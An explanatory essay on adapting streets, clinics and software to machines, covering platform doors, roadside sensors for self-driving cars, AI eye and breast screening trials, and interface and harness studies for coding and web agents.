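*Platform screen doors* keep people off the track. The train stops with its doors lined up with those on the platform, both sets open together, and the train leaves only after both have closed. Platforms without doors can use *track-intrusion detection*, in which sensors such as radar or light beams detect anyone who falls onto the track and the control system stops approaching trains. Vancouver's SkyTrain and Nuremberg's U2 and U3 lines run driverless trains with detection instead of platform doors.

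Unlike platform doors, sensors can't protect someone who falls too close to an arriving train. A train that enters a station at 60 km/h and slows by 1.2 metres per second every second needs about 116 metres to stop, so even a perfect sensor can't save someone who falls 50 metres in front of it. A human driver couldn't stop in time either, so a detection system can be as good as a watchful driver and still leave the platform unsafe. Sensors that react to litter would also stop trains unnecessarily.

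Platform screen doors protect passengers whether or not the train has a driver. Most of the evidence concerns suicides. According to *The effectiveness of platform screen doors for the prevention of subway suicides*, which used data from one South Korean operator, the doors can reduce suicides at stations, and full-height doors work better than half-height ones. The researchers did not examine whether people died by other methods or at other operators' stations, so the overall reduction in suicides may be smaller. Closed doors should also prevent accidental falls, but the study did not measure that.

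The main obstacle is fitting doors to old stations. According to *Subway platform barriers* (2026), from the MTA, which runs New York's subway, a study found that full-height doors were possible in only 27% of the system's 472 stations and would cost $7 billion. That is about $55 million for each station that could have them. The MTA has instead put waist-high guardrails along parts of the platform at 158 stations. These leave gaps where passengers board, so they give people some protection but could not replace a driver keeping watch.

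Other railways have had trouble with platform doors too. China Daily (2023) complained that the doors on Hong Kong's East Rail Line, then due by the end of 2025, were more than ten years late. NatCen's *Understanding, preventing and mitigating suicides* found doors highly effective in underground stations but of limited use on Britain's open railways, where people can reach the track in many other places. A new metro avoids much of the difficulty because its builders can design the platforms, trains and doors together.

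### Asking pedestrians to be predictable

In 2018, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, a former head of AI at the Chinese company Baidu, suggested that pedestrians should adapt somewhat to self-driving cars. A technical reason to do so is that software is more likely to identify people on a crosswalk, because the markings and traffic lights provide context (Los Angeles Times, 2018).

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, replied that Ng was "just redefining the goal posts to make the job easier". He added that if self-driving cars were safe only when completely separated from pedestrians and human drivers, the technology already existed in the form of trains.

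The roboticist Rodney Brooks also objected, in *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, that the cars were supposed to eliminate traffic deaths, but this promise now depended on everyone else changing their behaviour. If people could be persuaded to do that, he argued, they could start immediately and save lives without the new cars.

Brooks raises a second problem in *Unexpected Consequences of Self Driving Cars*. He imagines walking along a dark country road as a car approaches. He would climb into the bushes if necessary, because he couldn't tell whether the driver had seen him. On a city street, pedestrians and drivers often settle who goes first by eye contact and other small signals. IEEE Spectrum's *The Big Problem With Self-Driving Cars Is People* describes these exchanges in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where there are few marked crossings and people expect to cross anywhere.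 If a car can't take part in them, pedestrians may have to give way to it everywhere, as they do on the dark road.

But human drivers don't always read these signals well. Brad Templeton's *The dance between pedestrians and robocars* describes someone who walks towards the road intending to cross just behind a passing car. The driver sees them, brakes and waves them across in front, which delays both. A machine that could predict the pedestrian's path might handle this better by carrying on.

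Ng's advice is reasonable as ordinary road safety, since using a nearby crosswalk also helps human drivers. But it is a poor basis for deciding that a car is ready for public roads. Small children, people with dementia and drunk people are among the least likely to follow the advice, and a car has to avoid them anyway. Relying on the advice would also shift risk to bystanders, as would asking them to change their clothes.

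Progress since 2018 has also weakened the case for asking, since Waymo already reports few pedestrian injuries in cities where people still cross unpredictably.

### How walkers became jaywalkers

Pedestrians have come under similar pressure before. The historian Peter Norton told History News Network that in the early days of the car, it was up to drivers to avoid pedestrians. In 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*, Norton says motor vehicles killed 17,000 to 18,000 people in 1923, three-quarters of them pedestrians. The public mostly blamed the drivers.

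Car promoters worried about how governments might respond. In *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, Norton quotes Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, who warned of laws that would put "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. Hayes's solution was to persuade people that streets were for vehicles, which meant pedestrians would have to take more responsibility for their own safety.

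Laws alone had not changed how people walked, so the promoters also used ridicule. "Jay" was an insult for a country person who didn't know how to behave in a city. Norton told the University of Virginia (2006) that "jaywalker" cast doubt on pedestrians' place in the street and so strengthened cars' claim to it. According to *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007), by 1930 people routinely used the word for behaviour that had once been beyond reproach, and most agreed that streets were chiefly for motor traffic.

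Bunk's *Peter Norton* notes that Kansas City began arresting jaywalkers in 1912, before the campaigns that Norton emphasises, so the popular account in which the car industry invented jaywalking in the 1920s is too simple. Drivers, police and parents also wanted to prevent deaths, and cities full of fast cars would probably have needed some crossing rules even without propaganda. Norton's evidence is strongest on how organised motorists influenced those rules and who got the blame, but it can't show how streets would have developed without the motorists' influence.

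The comparison with self-driving cars is also imperfect, because motorists became a large group of voters, while a robotaxi fleet belongs to one company that can update all its cars. That company has less excuse for asking everyone else to adapt. Some places have meanwhile relaxed their jaywalking laws. Since 2023, police in California may stop someone for crossing outside a crosswalk only if there is an immediate danger of a collision.

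The history also suggests how a request could become a duty. If a city advises people to use crosswalks because robotaxis see them better there, an insurer might later argue that someone injured while crossing elsewhere was partly at fault. A city could prevent this by stating that the advice doesn't change anyone's legal responsibility.

### Beacons and roadside sensors

A bicycle could instead signal its presence by radio. In 2018, the bicycle maker Trek and the carmaker Ford were both working with Tome, a software company, on ways for bicycles to alert nearby cars. A beacon could help when a parked lorry hides a cyclist from both cameras and human drivers.

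But a beacon works only if the bicycle has one and the car can receive its signal. If 25% of bicycles and 4% of cars had the equipment, and the two were independent, the system would cover 1% of encounters. Batteries also run out. Cyclists would have to buy the beacons, and those without one might be accused of carelessness, as people without reflective clothing are.

Sensors at a junction don't require cyclists to carry anything. China is building such a system under its *vehicle-road-cloud integration* programme. Cameras and radar monitor the junction, and a roadside computer sends warnings by radio to cars with a suitable receiver. A city's cloud platform can also combine data from many junctions and send cars the timing of traffic light changes.

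Caixin Global's *Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Pilot Program to Include 20 Cities* (2024) reported the launch of the pilot to develop a unified framework by 2026. According to TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026), China had over 11,000 roadside units, and 20 cities had full-area coverage. But only about 4% of vehicles could communicate with the system in 2025, and carmakers offered the technology on fewer than 30 mass-production models. TechInsights expects that share to reach about 25% by 2030, depending partly on government mandates.

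These figures don't show whether crashes fell. They do show that covering the streets with sensors still leaves most encounters uncovered, because a sensor that spots a cyclist at one of these junctions can warn only roughly one car in 25.

The carmakers' reluctance is understandable. China Daily's *Smart cars, roads and online cloud integration urged to improve safety* notes that the radio equipment makes cars more expensive to produce and benefits drivers only on roads that are also equipped. Common standards might help. Internet Info Agency (2026) reported in January that China had drafted a standard for grading roadside equipment across the pilot cities, about 18 months after the pilot began. The standard's developers considered ten functions ready for wide use, including traffic signal information and cooperative emergency braking.

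#### The bill

Equipping a single junction can cost as much as 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), according to an industry employee cited in Caixin's *How the Wheels Could Fall Off China’s Road Connectivity Plan*. One Beijing project involved a preliminary investment of nearly 10 billion yuan, which most Chinese cities could not afford. Caixin Global's *Vehicle-Road-Cloud Paves the Way for Intelligent Driving* (2024) reported that proposed investments could exceed 600 billion yuan by the end of that year.

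Extending the system everywhere would cost much more. An analyst in Yicai Global's *China Is Working on Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Plan Likely to Cost USD376 Billion* estimated the cost at 1 to 2 million yuan per kilometre. For the country's 5.4 million kilometres of road, that comes to 5.4 to 10.8 trillion yuan. The $376 billion in the headline is the total if the cost falls to 500,000 yuan per kilometre.

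Wuhan is piloting a more economical "thin network" that covers key junctions and highways. This makes sense if the city chooses junctions where buildings or large vehicles often hide people from even excellent car sensors. Roadside sensors are harder to justify where a car can already detect everything it needs to.

### Why the warehouse floor can't be copied

Separation allows a warehouse robot to be simple, but it doesn't do the same for a car on a public street. A small calculation shows why. Suppose separation works perfectly wherever it is present. The share of all encounters in which the machine fails is then:

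(1 − c) × f

Here c is the coverage of the separation and f is the machine's failure rate when it meets someone without that protection.

Suppose a safety target allows one failure in 10,000 encounters. If barriers and vests cover 99.9% of encounters in a warehouse, the robot can fail in one of every ten remaining encounters and still meet the target. On a street where beacons or roadside warnings cover 4% of encounters, the car can fail in only one of every 9,600 remaining encounters. At 25% coverage, it can fail in one of every 7,500. The car's own perception therefore has to be almost as good as it would be without the equipment.

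Coverage is high in a warehouse because one company controls who enters. It can refuse entry to anyone without a vest and stop every robot if something goes wrong. A metro operator can't choose its passengers, but it controls the platform, the doors and the trains. Nobody has comparable control over a street. A city could ban cyclists without beacons, but many of them need that street to get to work or school.

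Warehouses and streets also differ in who pays and who benefits. Wurman and colleagues reported that a warehouse typically expected its Kiva system to pay for itself within one to three years. The owner paid for the floor and received the extra output, so it could compare the two directly, though it could still leave out injuries, since workers bear much of the harm. On a street, the city might buy the sensors, a carmaker the receivers and a cyclist the beacon, while a robotaxi company collects the fares, so each can reasonably wait for the others to pay first.

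Freeways are a partial exception, because many already exclude pedestrians and cyclists. A city could do something similar by fencing off a lane for robotaxis, but other people would lose that part of the street and the places where they used to cross it. The robotaxis would still need to recognise pedestrians and cyclists, because they would have to leave the lane to reach their passengers' doors.

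## Medical screening: clinics and reading workflows

A hospital controls its rooms, equipment and the order in which its staff work, so it should be easier to adapt to a machine than a street is. In Sweden, researchers redesigned how radiologists read mammograms (breast X-rays) to include AI, and tested the new routine against the old one. In Thailand, Google installed an AI system in clinics whose rooms and internet connections did not suit it, and nurses and patients had to work around the problems.

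### Pictures and routines made for human readers

Medical images are adjusted for human vision before anyone looks at them. A CT scanner records thousands of levels of density, many more than a person can tell apart as shades of grey, so radiologists look at one narrow band at a time. A common band for the brain is 80 units wide, on a scale that runs from about −1,000 for air to well over 1,000 for dense bone. Everything outside the band looks solid black or white. Manufacturers also calibrate medical screens so that equal steps in the image's values look like roughly equal steps in brightness.

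Software can read the original numbers, so it needs neither the band nor the calibrated screen. But if a hospital gives it only a picture processed for viewing, the software lacks any detail the processing removed.

People also compensate for bad conditions without noticing. In an article on photographing wounds, HMP Global Learning Network explains that human vision adapts to changes in room lighting, so clinicians see the colour of tissue consistently. Cameras don't adjust in the same way, so the values they record change with the light. A room can therefore seem adequate to a nurse but be too badly lit for a camera.

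The reading routine compensates for a different weakness, which is that radiologists miss cancers. In many countries two of them read each mammogram, a practice called *double reading*. If each missed 20% of cancers and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 4%. The real benefit is smaller, because a faint tumour is hard for everybody to see. England's eye-screening programme has up to three people grade its photographs, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Readers' time is scarce, and software might help a clinic decide which images need an extra reader.

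### Eye screening in Thailand

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called *diabetic retinopathy*, can cause blindness if doctors don't catch it early. Thailand's health ministry aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year, but the country had around 4.5 million diabetes patients and only 200 retinal specialists, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

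Google's system checked photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic retinopathy. It was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics that used it. The researchers, most of them from Google, visited regularly over eight months.

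Under the old routine, nurses took the photographs and emailed the normal-looking ones to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. Replies usually took another week or two. Nurses sometimes sent suspicious photographs by instant message, but even then they typically waited days for a reply. Most felt able to tell that an eye was abnormal but didn't know how to judge the severity. A result within minutes would therefore have been a great improvement.

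When the system worked, it sped up screening. Beede told MIT Technology Review that one nurse, who had screened 1,000 patients on her own, was "unstoppable" with it. Nurses also hoped to learn from the system's answers and to use them as proof when doctors dismissed the nurses' assessments.

But the system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and designed it to reject any image below a certain quality. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. They sometimes retook or edited a rejected photograph, which took time and didn't always help. The clinics also had to upload each photograph for processing, and several had slow connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and that her clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

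Patients whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for anyone who had no car or couldn't get time off work. Nurses found this especially frustrating when they saw no sign of disease in the photograph.

#### What a rejected photograph costs

Suppose the software grades 95% of clear photographs correctly but only 75% of poor ones, and a fifth of all photographs are poor. Its accuracy is 91% if it grades everything. Rejecting the poor photographs raises that to 95%, but 200 of every 1,000 patients then go home without a result.

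Rejection keeps the software from grading a blurred photograph as healthy, but it protects only the patients who make the second trip. Suppose 10 of those 200 patients need treatment and half of the 200 travel to the specialist. Five cases then remain undetected. If the software had graded the poor photographs and missed a quarter of the cases, two or three would have remained undetected. It would also have sent about 48 healthy people to a specialist by mistake, compared with the 190 healthy people who were told to go after a rejection.

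These figures are invented, and the choice also depends on why the photograph was poor. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* notes that cataracts, which cloud the lens of the eye, often make photographs impossible to grade. Patients with cataracts need to go to an eye clinic anyway. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* explains that screening programmes typically refer patients with ungradable photographs because half of those patients have significant eye disease.

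That rule makes less sense if the main problem is a bright room, because the patient then needs a better photograph rather than a specialist. The proportion of these patients with eye disease will probably be well below half. The software rejected photographs without distinguishing cloudy eyes from badly lit ones.

Human readers in the variability study also rejected photographs, calling between 3% and 27% of them ungradable. Google's system was within that range, though towards the strict end. An experienced clinician who knows the camera and the room can sometimes interpret an imperfect photograph.

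#### Repairs to the clinic and the model

During the study, the researchers changed the routine so that eye specialists reviewed rejected photographs alongside the patient's medical records and referred only those who needed it (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This saved some patients an unnecessary trip, but it took up the time of specialists, whose scarcity was the reason for bringing in AI. MIT Technology Review mentioned two other ideas, training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases and adjusting the model to cope better with imperfect pictures.

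Clinics can also improve the photograph. A darker room widens the pupil, so the camera captures more of the retina. England's programme widens the pupil with eye drops, although they blur the patient's vision for a few hours. Clinics in an American primary-care programme also produced unusable photographs, and one of the researchers suggested robotic cameras to reduce user error, according to The Hospitalist. Most of these changes would help a human grader as much as the software, so they would be worth making even if the clinic later dropped the AI.

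Newer programmes lose fewer patients at this stage. Atta (2026), in *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, reports that 93.6% of screenings in one programme succeeded and that only 1.56% of patients needed drops. The cost per diagnosed case was about 52% lower than when doctors referred patients for screening, largely because patients and their carers spent less. That programme differed from the Thai one in too many ways for a direct comparison, but it shows that a rejection rate of one in five isn't inevitable.

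#### Accurate in the clinic

The main accuracy results from Thailand were published two years after the fieldwork. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) covers 7,651 patients at nine primary-care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave results immediately, and regional retina specialists checked every photograph as a safety measure. Other specialists supplied the reference diagnosis.

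The system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, and the regional specialists detected 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. The system was therefore at least as good as the specialists at reading the photographs in real clinics.

The programme referred 2,412 patients (31.5%). That total combines referrals for diabetic eye disease, poor vision and ungradable photographs, so it doesn't show how many people travelled only because their photographs were ungradable. The study also had no comparison group that went through the old routine.

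In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary on the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) objected that its practical benefits were "implied but unproven". For example, an immediate result might persuade more people to see a specialist, but nobody had shown that it did. They also pointed out that Thailand's usual graders aren't retina specialists, so screening might be less accurate than in the study if those graders checked the software's results. Even perfect screening would do little for patients who couldn't get treatment.

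#### The programme in 2025 and 2026

Google now licenses the model to local companies. *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings for diabetic retinopathy* (Wang, 2025) announced a plan for about a million screenings in Thailand over ten years, free to patients. Wang put the number of people with diabetes in Thailand at 6 million, so the screenings, if spread evenly, would reach fewer than 2% of them each year. Google's *How AI is making eyesight-saving care more accessible in resource-constrained settings* adds that the licensees in Thailand and India still had to obtain local regulatory approval.

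The Thai health ministry has a larger plan with a different company, the drug maker Bayer. On 6 November 2026 they signed an agreement that includes developing AI for retinal screening. The ministry aims to raise the number of people screened from 2 million to 4 million, according to press material published by Sanook (2026), a Thai news site. Doubling the number of screenings would produce many more referrals, so the benefit depends on whether the country's few specialists can see those patients.

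### A trial of the whole visit in Tanzania

A randomised trial in Tanzania has since tested one of the benefits that Yuan and Lee called unproven. *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2026) reports that 2,378 people attended eye screening across 24 hospitals, half through the standard process and half through one supported by AI. Among patients whose disease was serious enough for a referral, 35.9% of the AI group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the standard group.

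LSHTM's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* reports that the AI group also received counselling immediately after the screening, so the trial can't separate the effect of the counselling from that of the software. Its designers set out to test an immediate decision and counselling together, according to the trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*. In practice the two go together, because a nurse can't advise a patient about a result that won't arrive for weeks.

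Even in the trial's better group, almost two-thirds of people who needed a specialist didn't attend within eight weeks. Patients with a failed photograph and no diagnosis have less reason to make the journey, so rejecting a photograph can matter a lot.

### One reader or two in Sweden

Unlike Thailand's eye screening, Sweden's mammography programme already had two radiologists read every examination. Researchers wanted to know whether AI could identify the examinations that needed only one.

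The MASAI trial included 105,915 women who attended screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Researchers randomly assigned 53,043 to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard double reading without AI, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

The new routine worked as follows:

1. The software analysed each woman's mammograms and gave the examination a risk score from 1 to 10.
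2. One radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9. Two radiologists read those that scored 10.
3. The software also marked suspicious areas to help the radiologists find cancers.

A radiologist still looked at every examination, so the software couldn't clear anyone on its own. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that interim results showed a 44% reduction in reading workload. Under standard double reading, 100 examinations take 200 readings. A 44% reduction leaves 112, so about 12 in every 100 examinations must have had a second reader, not counting discussions of doubtful cases.

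#### Cancers found and cancers missed

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson et al., January 2026) gives the full results. An *interval cancer* is one that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of the last scheduled one. *Sensitivity* is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening detected. *Specificity* is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared.

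| Outcome | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Interval cancers (calculated) | 82 | 93 |
| Cancers found at screening (calculated) | About 338 | About 262 |

The AI-supported group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference of 11 women between groups of more than 50,000 each. The difference was not statistically significant, and a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial mainly tested whether the new routine was *non-inferior*, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that it was.

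The improvement in sensitivity is clearer, and it was larger for women with extremely dense breasts. Dense tissue can hide tumours because both look white on a mammogram. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that sensitivity in this group was 71.1% with AI and 60% without.

Still, sensitivity can make the benefit look larger than it is. The AI-supported group had about 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Counting both kinds, that group had about 420 cancers and the other about 355, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening anyway. Others may have been growing so slowly that they would never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need.

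Gommers and colleagues also found fewer interval cancers with unfavourable characteristics in the AI-supported group. This is encouraging, because those cancers are the most important to catch early. The next screening rounds would provide better evidence. If the software found dangerous cancers sooner, the AI-supported group should have fewer of them later.

Even if none of the extra cancers had mattered, the new routine would have missed no more cancers than the old one, within the agreed margin, and used far less of the radiologists' time. Gommers, quoted in AJMC, said the time saved could free radiologists for other work and might shorten waiting times. The saving would be much smaller in the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

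### When radiologists trust a wrong answer

A second reader also protects against a radiologist's *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's answer even when it is wrong. *“AI will cure cancer” misunderstands both AI and medicine* (2024) cites a systematic review of 74 studies that found this bias in a range of fields, including healthcare.

Radiologists are susceptible to automation bias as well. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to place mammograms in the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their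 accuracy still fell from about 82% to about 46%.

The Swedish routine could make this bias more dangerous. If a cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads the examination, and the score may make that radiologist less suspicious. Suppose a radiologist normally misses 20% of such cancers but 40% after seeing a low score. Two independent readers without AI would miss 4%, so the Swedish routine would miss ten times as many of these cancers.

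The trial measured the consequences of such mistakes, however. A cancer that both the software and the radiologist missed would often have shown up later as an interval cancer, and the AI-supported group had no more of those than the other group. Any harm from over-reliance therefore did not outweigh the software's help. An experiment with planted errors can show that radiologists follow bad advice, but the results of a trial of the whole routine also depend on how often the advice is bad and how often it is useful.

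That balance could change if radiologists become less careful after years of good advice, or if an update or a new X-ray machine alters the software's mistakes. Hospitals that adopt the routine should keep counting interval cancers, and could give a random sample of low-scoring examinations a second reader to find problems sooner. They could also have radiologists record an opinion before seeing the score, though this might take back some of the time the software saves.

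### Who absorbed the mismatch

The Swedish researchers changed the software's role, the number of readers and the radiologists' task together, then compared the result with the existing service. In terms of the four-way comparison, they tested people in the human-tuned setting (A) against people and a machine in a setting arranged for both (D). Comparing A with D doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the software's marks and how much from its choice of second readers. But it is enough to show whether the new routine as a whole is better than the current one, which is mostly what a health service needs to know.

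In Thailand, the software required a photo quality that clinics often couldn't achieve in what Beede and colleagues call an "imperfect, resource-constrained environment". Nurses spent time on retakes and patients spent time and money on travel, but none of this lowered the system's measured accuracy. This is a form of risk transfer, though nobody seems to have intended it.

The contrast isn't entirely fair to Google. The Swedish service was well equipped and had a second reader available, whereas many Thai patients had waited weeks for a single opinion. The Thai fieldwork was also part of a supervised study, and the researchers found the problems, published them and changed the referral rule. A company that had tested only accuracy might have sold the system more widely before anyone noticed the problems.

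According to MIT Technology Review, the American and European rules for clearing medical AI in 2020 focused on accuracy and did not explicitly require better outcomes for patients. Some newer trials still measure only part of what matters. *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening System (DeepEye)* (Kongmalai and Opaswattana, 2026) reports a randomised trial at a Thai hospital, with screening time and diagnostic accuracy as the stated outcomes. Those measures are useful, but a patient can get a fast, accurate result and never see a specialist.

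A trial of Thailand's planned expansion could randomly assign clinics to the old routine or the new one and count how many people with sight-threatening disease receive treatment in time. It should include everyone who comes for screening, so that a patient whose photograph is rejected and who never returns counts as a failure of the service, and it should record patients' travel and lost wages. If the new routine did badly, the ministry could compare the cost of darker rooms and better cameras with the cost of a model that accepts poorer photographs.

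## Software and websites adapted to AI agents

An *AI agent* repeatedly takes an action, reads the result and chooses the next action. When it works on a computer, its environment is software, which is much cheaper to change than a road or a clinic. Researchers can also change the software while keeping the model the same, which makes it easier to measure the effect of the change.

### Screens and commands made for people

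Menus save people from memorising commands, and people can tolerate a crowded screen because they can ignore most of it. A command line, or shell, is a text window where the user types instructions. With it, users have to remember more, but experts can work quickly.

Language models have different weaknesses from human programmers. Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, point out that a model has to process all the text it receives, and that irrelevant text can make it perform worse. Many shell commands print nothing when they succeed, which an experienced programmer understands but which can confuse a model.

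Agents that work from screenshots may also choose the right button but miss it when they click. *WebFovea* (2026) distinguishes these agents, which click at a position on the screen, from agents that read a numbered list of the page's buttons and links, taken from its code.

### The same model with two interfaces

Yang and colleagues built an interface for agents and tested it on 300 real bug reports from Python projects. A bug counted as fixed if the agent's code passed the project's tests. The agent ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a model now long outdated.

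With the purpose-built interface it solved 18.0% of the tasks, compared with 11.0% in a plain Linux shell. Both versions included a worked example. Without the example, the shell figure fell to 7.3%. The researchers also changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Part of the interface | Full version (18.0% solved) | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Replaces chosen lines, shows the result and rejects edits with serious errors | No error check: 15.0%. No editor: 10.3% |
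| Search | Lists all matches briefly, up to 50 | One match at a time: 12.0%. No search commands: 15.7% |
| File viewer | Shows 100 lines | 30 lines: 14.3%. Whole file: 12.7% |
| History | Keeps the last five outputs and shortens older ones | Keeps everything: 15.0% |

One search tool, modelled on the editors programmers use, showed the agent matches one at a time. A person using such an editor looks at a few matches and stops, but the agent tended to go through every match, which could use up its budget. It did worse with this tool than with no special search commands.

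The error check addressed another weakness, agents' difficulty recovering from a failed edit. An agent that started editing had a 90.5% chance of eventually making a valid edit, but the chance dropped to 57.2% after one failed edit. The check rejected faulty edits immediately, which kept them from causing more errors.

The model, the tasks and the scoring stayed the same, so the difference comes from the setting and not from better training. The experiment covers only the two machine cells of the four-way comparison, C and D. Programmers might also benefit from an editor that rejects broken code, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain is specific to machines. Unlike Firestone's matched constraints, which are meant to compare minds, the interface was meant to get work done.

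The seven-point gain is also uncertain, since a rough 95% confidence interval with 300 tasks runs from 1 to 13 points. The full version and the one without search commands differed by only seven tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

### Stronger models in a plain shell

Later models need much less help with this kind of work. SWE-bench, the benchmark Yang and colleagues took their tasks from, now compares models in a shell with no special tools. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a simple agent program of about 100 lines scored 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5, while a far more elaborate one scored 77.6%. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the software around the model.

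That software, including the tools, instructions and checks, is called a *harness* or *scaffold*. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, kept most of the harness fixed and compared ready-made tools for reading, searching and editing files with a shell alone. These are their results on 500 bug-fixing tasks:

| Model | Solved with tools | Solved with shell only | Cost per task, tools | Cost per task, shell only |
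|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 25.2% | 10.2% | $0.09 | $0.03 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 44.0% | 42.4% | $0.34 | $0.35 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 65.8% | 69.4% | $2.33 | $1.11 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6% | 45.4% | $3.14 | $1.72 |

The three Nemotron models fit a simple pattern in which weak models need the tools and strong ones do better without them. In the shell-only version, the smallest kept trying to use tools it had learned in training but didn't have. The largest combined several operations in one command, so it needed fewer steps.

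Mistral's model is an exception to this pattern. It was the best of the four with tools, but without them almost a third of its runs ended before it had edited any file. On a different benchmark, made up of 89 command-line tasks, it solved six more with the shell alone than with the tools. A strong model can therefore still depend on a familiar interface for some tasks.

Harder tasks can also make a richer harness more useful. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a minimal harness with OpenCode, a full commercial-style one. On bug fixing, OpenCode's advantage shrank from about 6 percentage points with an older Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest. But in writing whole programs from scratch, only the newest models consistently benefited from OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 with the minimal harness and 51.7 with OpenCode.

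Adding more software around the model didn't always help, however. Automatically shortening the agent's history cut the amount of text it used by more than half but lowered Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.9 points, probably because the agent lost details it needed later. Shortening old output had helped GPT-4 Turbo in 2024, though.

Hu and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained recent models specifically on bug fixing, which would make the harness less necessary. In that case, a change to the model would have replaced a change to its environment. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) studied when this is possible by training student models to match a teacher that had a scaffold. Students the same size as the teacher fell short, but larger students, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap.

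The trend isn't universal, either. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds when answering general research questions. The prediction failed, because the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions.

Success rates also leave out cost. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), one fairly small model completed the same software task under every scaffold, but the most expensive run cost 139 times as much as the cheapest. It makes sense to retest a harness whenever the model changes. A tool that no longer helps is easy to remove, whereas a city may be stuck with roadside sensors for years.

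### Websites that agents can query

Websites can give agents a more direct route than their human pages. An *application programming interface* (API) is a set of commands that one program uses to request data or actions from another. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, built four simulated online shops and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a product or completing a purchase. The agents used one of four routes:

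- **Human web pages:** The agent followed links and filled in forms.
- **A search index:** The agent searched text that a program had already collected from the pages.
- **APIs described in the Model Context Protocol (MCP):** This standard tells agents what functions a service offers.
- **NLWeb:** Each shop answered questions in ordinary language with data in a standard format.

| Route | Tasks completed exactly | Average time | Average cost |
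|---|---|---|---|
| Human web pages | 57% | 291 seconds | $0.52 |
| Search index | 68% | 50 seconds | $0.10 |
| MCP | 62% | 62 seconds | $0.27 |
| NLWeb | 64% | 53 seconds | $0.10 |

The three alternative routes saved a lot of time, but their gain in accuracy isn't purely due to structure. They also used a more advanced search method than the shops' ordinary search boxes, and a person might have found more products with it too. On vague requests, such as finding a suitable keyboard for remote work, the pages built for humans did about as well as the alternatives.

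Structured access can make an agent less capable. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models on 729 tasks across three business platforms. Agents with a fixed list of tools completed 33% to 39% of the tasks, compared with 69% to 80% for agents using a browser and 73% to 79% for agents that wrote their own commands for the platforms' APIs. Using the browser cost roughly two to eight times as much as writing commands directly.

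The fixed lists failed mainly because they lacked tools the agents needed. One agent found an iPad in a company's catalogue but had no tool for ordering it, so it filed a support ticket instead. When the researchers replaced the list with one general tool that could send any request to the API, most of the gap disappeared.

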